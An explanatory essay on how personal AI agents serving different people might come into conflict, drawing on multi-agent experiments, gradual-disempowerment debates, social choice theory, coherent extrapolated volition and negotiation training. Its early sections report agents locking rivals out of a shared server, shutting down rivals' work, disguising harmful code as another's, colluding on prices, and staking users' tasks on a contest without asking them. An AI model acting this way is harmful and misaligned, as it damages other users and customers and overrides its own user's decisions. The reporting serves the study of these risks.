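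The agents did well when they could work in parallel without depending on one another. Forty-five agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They built tools, specialised and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, but processed only about a quarter as much text. Roughly half of the group's discoveries were also in places the separate agents had not been told to search. In the rest of the code, the two methods were about equally efficient.

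In one experiment, agents did badly at sharing a scarce resource when they had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The race for a flat would be similarly wasteful if everyone's agent kept refreshing the landlord's page.

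Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices at the same time. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claudes, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would. If millions of users rely on a few models, agents across a whole market could make the same mistake.

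Anthropic also ran a market with three to eight agents as sellers. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit, so competition should have kept their prices low. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. If agents can help 10,000 residents organise against a factory, they could also help eight shops keep prices high for their customers.

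Krier argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that planners can't know what people on the spot know. He expects agents to bring this local knowledge out, which is central to his case, and another test bears on whether they do. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which property to buy. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5, one of the strongest models in the study, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. For the other models the figure was between 17 and 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents had no conflicting interests and so no reason to hide anything, but they failed to mention what only they knew, or gave way once the group seemed to agree.

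In the experiment closest to a dispute between users, which Anthropic calls a turf war, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first, and each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked one another out of the system, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised harmful code as someone else's. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended either with one agent winning by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents apologised, cleaned up their code and asked for a human to step in.

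This shows that a capable agent with a legitimate instruction may attack a rival before finding out why the rival is in its way, but not how often personal agents would do so. The agents in this case shared one server, could shut one another out, and had no rule about whose instruction came first. Ana's agent, by contrast, will usually know that other people want the flat, and it can't lock Ben's agent out of the landlord's email.

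The experiment also had no real users to say whether they liked the truce. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks. One contestant looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. A contest may be a sensible way to end a fight, but users might not want an agent to stake their request on one without asking them.

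Every agent in a turf war episode ran on the same model, so the results don't show what happens when one side has a stronger agent. Such mismatches will be common among personal agents, and may be the norm when a person deals with a company.

### Companies and states will have agents as well

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger they call *gradual disempowerment*. In their account, many small advances let AI replace human work and thought, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. One proposed remedy is to give everyone a loyal agent. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) argues that this would help but would not be enough.

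He points out that companies and states have goals too. For the sake of argument, he supposes that individuals have 60 per cent of the world's power to get things done, while companies and states have 20 per cent each. If only individuals received agents, their share would grow. But companies and states will have agents too, and they can pay for much more computing power.

Rich companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can. Kulveit thinks AI will increase this advantage. Today both sides think with human brains, so Ana has some chance of outwitting the company's best lawyer. A cheap model would have much less chance against the best model available, which the company could run for as long as it was willing to pay.

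AI would also make companies better at coordinating their work. A company now relies on employees, who lose information and wait for one another's decisions. Copies of an AI working for the company could share information and pursue one strategy. Even if each copy were no more capable than Ana's agent, the copies would coordinate more easily than the agents of 10,000 people who want different things.

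Individuals could therefore lose ground even if every personal agent were loyal. Suppose agents let individuals do twice as much, and companies and states five times as much. Individuals' share would fall from Kulveit's 60 per cent to 120/(120 + 100 + 100), or 37.5 per cent. Ana could still do twice as much as before, which would help her learn Portuguese, but her share matters more if she wants to win a lawsuit against the company that owns her building.

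Kulveit thinks personal agents are still worth having, since it would be worse if only companies and states had AI working for them. But he thinks people also need institutions that protect their power, especially something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

He admits that one step of the argument is uncertain, because nobody has a good theory of how a difference in thinking power changes the outcome of a negotiation. His research group tried to study this by having AIs bargain with one another, but ran short of money. Project Deal has since measured the effect on prices, but only among colleagues selling small items, which is very different from a lawsuit against a large company.

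Kulveit was partly answering Ryan Greenblatt, whose post *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* makes the best case that personal agents could protect people. Greenblatt points out that people already have power through their savings, shares and votes. If good agents arrive early enough, they could invest their users' money as well as anyone else's agents do. They could also warn shareholders about to lose control of a company, or voters about to lose control of a government, in time to act. On this view, Ana's agent has to be good enough to stop her from losing what she has, but it doesn't have to beat a corporation at everything.

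Greenblatt suggests two ways to keep personal agents competitive. Companies could release new models more often, so that the public's models aren't far behind the ones the companies use themselves. The law could also require companies to let outside firms retrain their models, which could then compete to serve users most loyally. Reisman and Whitt similarly call for a right to agents that work with other companies' systems, but they expect businesses to resist.

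*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* supports part of this defence. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. The post therefore argues that everyone is unlikely to lose power unless the AI systems have goals of their own. But it also argues that power would probably become concentrated among the few people who own most of the capital or run companies and governments.

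That is little comfort to somebody who owns nothing. One commenter on Greenblatt's post asks what an agent could do for a low-paid worker who has lost their job to robots and has nothing left to bargain with. Another reader, replying to Kulveit's post, argues that the rich would still do better even if everyone's agent were equally clever, because some of the best investments are open only to people with a lot of money. If Ana's €1,000 grows by 4 per cent a year and a rich neighbour's €100,000 grows by 7 per cent, after thirty years the neighbour will be about 235 times as rich as Ana, up from 100 times.

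Another of these replies is that personal agents can coordinate too, at least when their users share values. This seems right for residents who all breathe the same fumes. Coordination helps less when the residents have to decide whose street the lorries should use, because their agents have to bargain with one another first.

Greenblatt's defence is therefore most convincing for people who have property to protect. A vote is the main exception, because everyone has one, but it matters only while the state counts votes and obeys the result. An agent can tell Ana how to use her vote but can't make the state do either, so Kulveit's point about institutions still holds.

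### A minimum for everyone

Krier is less worried about inequality in the long run. He observes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, and expects agents to become cheap in the same way. But agents, unlike phones, would negotiate against each other, so a billionaire could still gain from having a better one.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, consider this direct competition one of two things that set agents apart from earlier technologies. The other is that a user can delegate work to many agents at once, which is more like having a staff than having a better tool. They divide the inequality into three parts:

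- *Availability* is whether a person can use an agent at all. Someone may have a legal right to one but lack the money, the language or the skill to use it.
- *Quality* includes intelligence, speed and reliability, as well as which outside systems the agent can reach. A brilliant agent that can't log in to the housing portal can only give advice.
- *Quantity* is how many agents a person can run. Ten agents can pursue ten approaches at once, though they add less if they all think alike.

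The number and quality of a person's agents can partly substitute for each other, since several modest agents with different methods sometimes beat a single better one. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few other resources may depend most on their agents, so a bad agent or an interrupted service would hurt them most. Platform owners also affect how much an agent is worth. *The Coasean Singularity*, a study of agents in digital markets, argues that much will depend on whether agents can work across platforms or only within them.

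Agents could also reduce inequality. Sharp and colleagues describe public agents that would fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out because the paperwork is too hard. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that although people with weaker agents may lose to people with stronger ones, agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

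Several people have proposed guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of agent service. Krier compares this to public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He suggests vouchers for agent services that would be generous for healthcare, education and democratic decisions but wouldn't cover parking disputes. Alternatively, everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to use as they like, so that no official has to decide which of their needs are essential. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that justice requires a fair share of whatever people need for almost any plan of life. They leave open how good the basic agent should be, and whether the government should run it or subsidise private ones. A single public provider could weaken competition and become hard to leave.

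It would also need protection from the government. One reply to Kulveit's post proposes that the state give each citizen an equally powerful agent, adjusted to that citizen's values, and have all the agents debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. A commenter on Greenblatt's post warns that in any central scheme like this, the government could reasonably require every agent to obey the law first, and then rewrite the law to control the agents.

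A minimum also helps more with some problems than with others. If Ana qualifies for a housing benefit of €300 a month, an agent that fills in the form correctly will get her the full amount, however good Ben's agent is. But if she and Ben are competing for the same flat, a basic agent may lose to a premium one every time. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, some researchers would have agents carry credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar ability. That could make a sale between two neighbours fairer. But if Ana has a basic agent and a landlord has a premium one, the rule would stop her from renting his flats unless he agreed to use a weaker agent.

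## Could one rule, or separate worlds, end the conflicts?

Even if everyone had a decent agent, Ana and Ben would still have to bargain over one flat, and the result would depend on their money, their patience and their agents' skill. Some proposals would replace the bargaining with either a single rule that turns everyone's wishes into one decision, or an arrangement in which people no longer share the things they fight over.

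### Adding up utilities

The simplest rule is to choose whatever produces the highest total utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that utilitarian philosophers such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick assumed, without arguing for it, that people's utilities should be added together. The economist John Harsanyi gave arguments for adding them.

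In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proves that a group's decision rule must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the members' utilities if three conditions hold. Each member ranks risky options by expected utility. The rule also ranks them by expected utility, using its own utility function. Finally, if every member is indifferent between two options, the rule ranks them equally.

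A small case shows why. Ana and Ben each have one wish, and neither cares about the other's. Under one plan, a coin toss decides whose wish comes true. Under another, both wishes come true on heads and neither does on tails. Each person has an even chance either way, so neither minds which plan the rule picks, and the rule must value the plans equally. If *V* is the value the rule gives to an outcome, then:

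½*V*(Ana's wish) + ½*V*(Ben's wish) = ½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither)

If we set *V*(neither) at 0, the value of granting both wishes must equal the value of granting only Ana's plus the value of granting only Ben's.

Someone who cares about equality could reject the third condition, because Ana and Ben always end up equally well off under the second plan and never do under the first. The economist Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. If Ana and Ben would gain equally from the flat, the sum is the same whether the landlord gives it to Ana or tosses a coin, yet most people think the coin toss is fairer.

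The larger difficulty for personal agents is that the theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Imagine that Ana and Ben's building can afford either soundproofing or a bicycle shed:

| | Soundproofing | Bicycle shed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | 9 | **10** |
| **Total if Ana's numbers are doubled** | **15** | 12 |

Doubling Ana's numbers reverses the result, even though she would still make the same choices, so her agent could serve her by reporting the larger numbers. Ben's agent could then double his, and neither agent would have a reason to stop.

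We could make every agent use the same scale, with 0 for its user's worst option and 1 for the best. Soundproofing and the shed would then tie. But this treats someone who barely cares as if they cared as much as anyone else, and it doesn't stop agents from exaggerating. Suppose the building can also leave the money unspent, which Ana and Ben both value at 0. Soundproofing then scores 1 for Ana and 0.375 for Ben, while the shed scores 0.33 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so soundproofing wins by 1.375 to 1.33. If Ben's agent claims that soundproofing is worth nothing to him, soundproofing's total falls to 1 and the shed wins.

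People compare each other's feelings every day. Harsanyi thought we do it by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's tastes, and that we rely less on our own value judgements as we learn more about the people we are comparing. A neighbour can tell that Ana's asthma attack matters more than Ben's dislike of a colour. Rough comparisons like this may be enough when the difference is large, but they are much less reliable when it is small and all the evidence comes from agents with a reason to exaggerate.

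### Voting

A vote avoids the problem of scales, because it can use only the order in which people rank the options. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to decide what to do with a courtyard:

- Ana prefers a garden to parking, and parking to a playground.
- Ben prefers parking to a playground, and a playground to a garden.
- Carla prefers a playground to a garden, and a garden to parking.

Ana and Carla outvote Ben to put the garden above parking. Ana and Ben put parking above the playground. But Ben and Carla put the playground above the garden, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the neighbours vote on two options and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins, so their agents would fight over the order of the votes.

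In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this isn't only a defect of majority voting. Take any finite group of two or more people who rank three or more options, with ties allowed, and any rule that turns their rankings into a group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete group ranking without circles, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
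- The group's order for any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

Suppose the neighbours instead give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. With the rankings above, all three options get 3 points. If Ana now moves the playground above parking, the playground gets 4 points and beats the garden, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. This breaks the third condition. Agents can also gain by lying under this rule. If Ana really prefers the playground to parking, her agent can turn the garden's defeat into a tie by claiming the opposite.

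Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this temptation is general. If three or more options can win and the rule doesn't use chance, someone will sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, unless one person dictates the result. Most human voters don't know enough about their neighbours to exploit this, but an agent that can predict how everyone else will vote might be able to.

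Despite Arrow's theorem, voting works well for some questions. Suppose the neighbours are choosing how warm to keep the stairwell, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. The middle person's favourite then beats every other temperature, and if the rule is to pick the middle favourite, nobody can gain by lying about theirs. But a choice between a garden, parking and a playground has no natural middle.

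### When private choices leave both people worse off

A majority can also interfere in things that are none of its business. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, thinks society should let you choose whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people want you to sleep on your back.

Letting each person decide within their own sphere, the obvious remedy, can conflict with choosing what everyone prefers. Sen proves that no rule can guarantee both for every possible set of preferences, even when people control very little. His first condition is only that at least two people each have one pair of options, differing only in something private to them, for which their own preference settles the order. His second, the "Paretian" condition (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

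His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude and Lewd each get to choose between reading the book himself and having nobody read it. Prude prefers that nobody read it and Lewd prefers to read it, so Lewd does. But both men would rather Prude read it, Prude because he wants to keep it from Lewd, and Lewd because he is delighted by the thought of Prude having to read it.

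Loyal agents might notice this and draw up a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Once they have signed it, though, Prude would rather not read the book, and Lewd would rather read it himself than leave it unread. Each agent would have to monitor the other man's reading, which would destroy the privacy the rights were supposed to protect.

The paradox also disappears if the rule ignores what Dworkin called external preferences, which here are each person's wishes about what the other reads. Prude's only remaining wish is not to read the book and Lewd's is to read it, so both get what they want. Both would still prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd, but the rule can't allow that. For personal agents this seems the better choice, at least when people haven't made a deal themselves, because an agent that pursued every opinion its user had about other people's reading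 would constantly bother them.

### Acting only where wishes agree

People might have fewer such conflicts if they knew more and had thought for longer. Under a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, a very powerful AI would predict what everybody would want on reflection, taking into account how they would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together". It would act only where those wishes agree.

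Yudkowsky would count how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He also thinks that blocking an action should take less agreement than carrying one out, and that the AI should need more agreement the more narrowly it would steer the future.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, illustrates this with pizza. Nearly everyone would agree on reflection that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of topping alone.

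Ana and Ben's dispute over the flat is more like the toppings example. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, Arbital suggests looking for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you could find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. So even if this proposal worked perfectly, it might only toss a coin for Ana and Ben or leave them to sort it out.

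Its main attraction is that people can accept the procedure before they know the result. Arbital gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a preferred figure into an AI, and neither wants a figure halfway between. But both might agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence.

People would still have to agree on whose wishes to extrapolate. A commenter on Arbital lists possible answers, including everyone alive equally, everyone who has ever lived, future generations, and people in proportion to their present influence. The choice affects the outcome, so the physicists' solution can't be used until somebody has made it.

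We also don't know how much agreement there would be. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that better information could end many disputes, since people often disagree about facts rather than values. But it gives several reasons to doubt that reflection would lead everyone to agree. For example, health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, which is partly why people now agree that they are good. That agreement may end once everybody has plenty of both. Someone who values pleasure might then want a life of undisturbed bliss, which someone who values getting what they want might regard as empty.

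Present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In 1890, after strong pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation that Mormons should give up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If people no longer had to trade with their neighbours or fear their disapproval, their values might drift apart again. Forethought compares reflection to a walk in which two people set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

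Forethought asks whether people would agree on a nearly ideal future, which is a very demanding standard. Ana and Ben could disagree about the purpose of life and still agree not to poison the water supply. Reflection may well produce enough agreement to forbid disasters but not enough to settle most disputes.

### Bargaining with people who want others to suffer

People who don't come to agree could trade. Forethought imagines one group that wants a pleasant, familiar kind of future and another that wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took every other galaxy within reach, both could get nearly everything they wanted.

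Arbital describes a similar variant of coherent extrapolated volition, based on Nick Bostrom's parliament. Each delegate has limited influence and can use more of it on the issues that matter most to the people it represents. A small group that cared deeply about animals could then protect them, as long as most other people gained little from hurting them.

These negotiations need a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants other people to suffer.

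Suppose 99 people out of 100 would use total power to create a wonderful future for everyone, worth 1 to each ordinary person. The hundredth would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. A future with nothing in it is worth 0. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect on average:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the other 99 would do better to give the hundredth person every resource in the universe in return for a promise not to create the hell. Even if only one person in 1,000 wanted it, the average would be 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899. If the value of the future is proportional to the resources people have, the others should be willing to give up as much as a tenth of everything to that thousandth of the population.

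Refusing to bargain under threat doesn't help here, because the hundredth person isn't bluffing and would create the hell for its own sake.

In a 2023 note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and says it is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to carry out the proposal.

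Arbital also describes a safeguard against a different danger, that most people might turn out to be selfish on reflection. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and use the result to approve or reject the plan for humanity. If the plan failed this check, the AI would extrapolate humanity's wishes again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the second plan also failed, the AI would shut down. This would probably exclude anyone who wanted to create a hell, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

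A different disagreement point would help more directly. If failed talks left each person in control of an equal share of resources, with no way to touch other people or their shares, the hundredth person could do little harm and the others would have no reason to make concessions. But people would need rights before the bargaining began, because someone would have to decide what counts as touching another person.

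### A world for each person

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, thinks we probably can't merge everyone's values without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes giving each person a simulated world, run by a superintelligent AI that would continually adjust it to that person's values. A person might enter as a digital copy, or stay in their body while robots looked after it. Ana and Ben could both have the quiet flat without compromising on even the smallest detail. If Ana regretted a decision, she might be able to undo it.

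Yampolskiy claims that separate worlds would be better for everyone except people who want others to have less of what they value. Separate worlds would remove many conflicts over space, noise and scarce goods. But his exception doesn't cover everyone whose wishes depend on what happens outside their own world.

Ana wants to have dinner with her sister. Yampolskiy suggests that simulated people with no inner experience could populate each world, and that it would probably be best for users to forget they were in a simulation. Ana might then enjoy the dinner just as much, but her wish was to see her sister, who would be somewhere else. If the simulated sister did have experiences, she would have wishes too, and Ana's world would no longer belong to one person.

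Two people could also share a world if they agreed on values acceptable to both. Yampolskiy admits that this world would suit each of them less well, so he would give them a "divorce" option. This is sensible, but it brings back the original problem. If Ben wants to stay with Ana and she wants to leave, the divorce gives her what she wants and leaves him with a copy of her.

The simulations also need energy and computing power. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of them. That would be plenty if everyone's wishes had a limit. But Forethought points out that some people might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more copies of themselves. Two such people would compete for every unit of computing power, just as Ana and Ben compete for the flat. Yampolskiy lists resource allocation as one of the unsolved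 problems.

Some wishes are about the outside world. Ben might want a real rainforest to survive, his real children to be happy, or real people to stop eating meat. The AI could make him believe these things had happened without making them happen. If another user wanted to replace the forest with computers to enlarge their own simulation, the two would need a way to decide what happened to it. Yampolskiy also expects that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other worlds or the machines that run them, and he leaves the security of both to future work. Everyone would still depend on one shared system, and whoever controlled it could switch off any of the worlds.

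### Training agents to compromise

It might be easier to change the agents than the world. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find solutions when two people's values conflict. Another model wrote 1,100 practice dilemmas, ranging from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to how to handle a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. The researchers also used 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one who wants to cut costs and one who cares most about quality.

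The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, played one persona, and a frozen copy played the other. They had up to seven rounds to agree on a concrete plan. GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had agreed and scored the final answer from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation without an agreement scored 0. The model attempted each dilemma eight times, and training made it more likely to respond as it had in the higher-scoring attempts.

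During training, the share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent. Anantaprayoon and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 compare different models' answers to 100 new dilemmas. They counted a win only if GPT-5.2 picked the same answer after the order of the two was swapped, and they left out inconsistent verdicts.

| Comparison | Wins for the first model on resolving conflict |
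|---|---|
| Trained by negotiating vs untrained | 63% |
| Trained on the same standard without negotiating vs untrained | 42% |
| Trained by negotiating vs trained without negotiating | 73% |

The middle row shows that training a model towards a shared ideal without practice with an opponent made it worse at resolving disputes, because it tended to propose plans that matched the ideal but weren't practical. Adding practice with an opponent seems to have helped, although the study did not test which part of the training made the difference.

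One of their examples shows how far this is from settling a real dispute. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily. That would satisfy both, but if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice.

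The experiment paired agents running on the same model, and no people judged the results. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups would bring new problems, such as coalitions, and that quick agreement may be premature compromise. Premature compromise is a particular concern for personal agents because the scoring gives no credit for walking away, even when Ana needs her agent to do so because another seller has offered her a better desk. The scoring also rewards agents for meeting a standard that neither user chose. An agent trained this way might make a good mediator, but Ana would have reason to worry if it were her only representative.

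### Rules that bind every agent

Societies already handle incompatible wishes through rights, contracts and courts. These mostly establish who is entitled to decide, rather than who wants something more or what everyone would want after long reflection. The landlord may choose his tenant, within the limits of discrimination law. Once he has signed a lease with Ana, Ben's agent has to look elsewhere, however much Ben wanted the flat. If Ana promised Ben €500 to withdraw, a court can make her pay.

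Such rules help most when they apply to every agent. If no agent may hide a serious fault, flood a landlord with applications or cancel a stranger's gym booking, a user can't gain an advantage by choosing an agent that does these things.

Yudkowsky suggests something similar even for a world with a superintelligent AI. He thinks the AI should use humanity's extrapolated wishes to choose a small set of background rules that people can learn and understand in full, instead of managing every detail of their lives. Agents could follow a rulebook of a million pages, but Ana couldn't tell whether the rules were fair to her.

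Legislators still have to write the rules, usually by voting, so Arrow's problem returns. Agents that could find a lie that benefits their users in a vote on a courtyard could look for one in an election too. The rules also have to settle who starts with which rights. Courts are also slow. An agent can cancel another member's booking in a second, and a judgment months later won't give that member back the class they missed.

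Rights also determine whose wish prevails, but the other person's wish remains. If the law lets Ana cook meat in her own kitchen, Ben's agent can't stop her. It could still look for a flat where he wouldn't smell her cooking, but moving wouldn't fulfil his wish if he wants Ana to give up meat.
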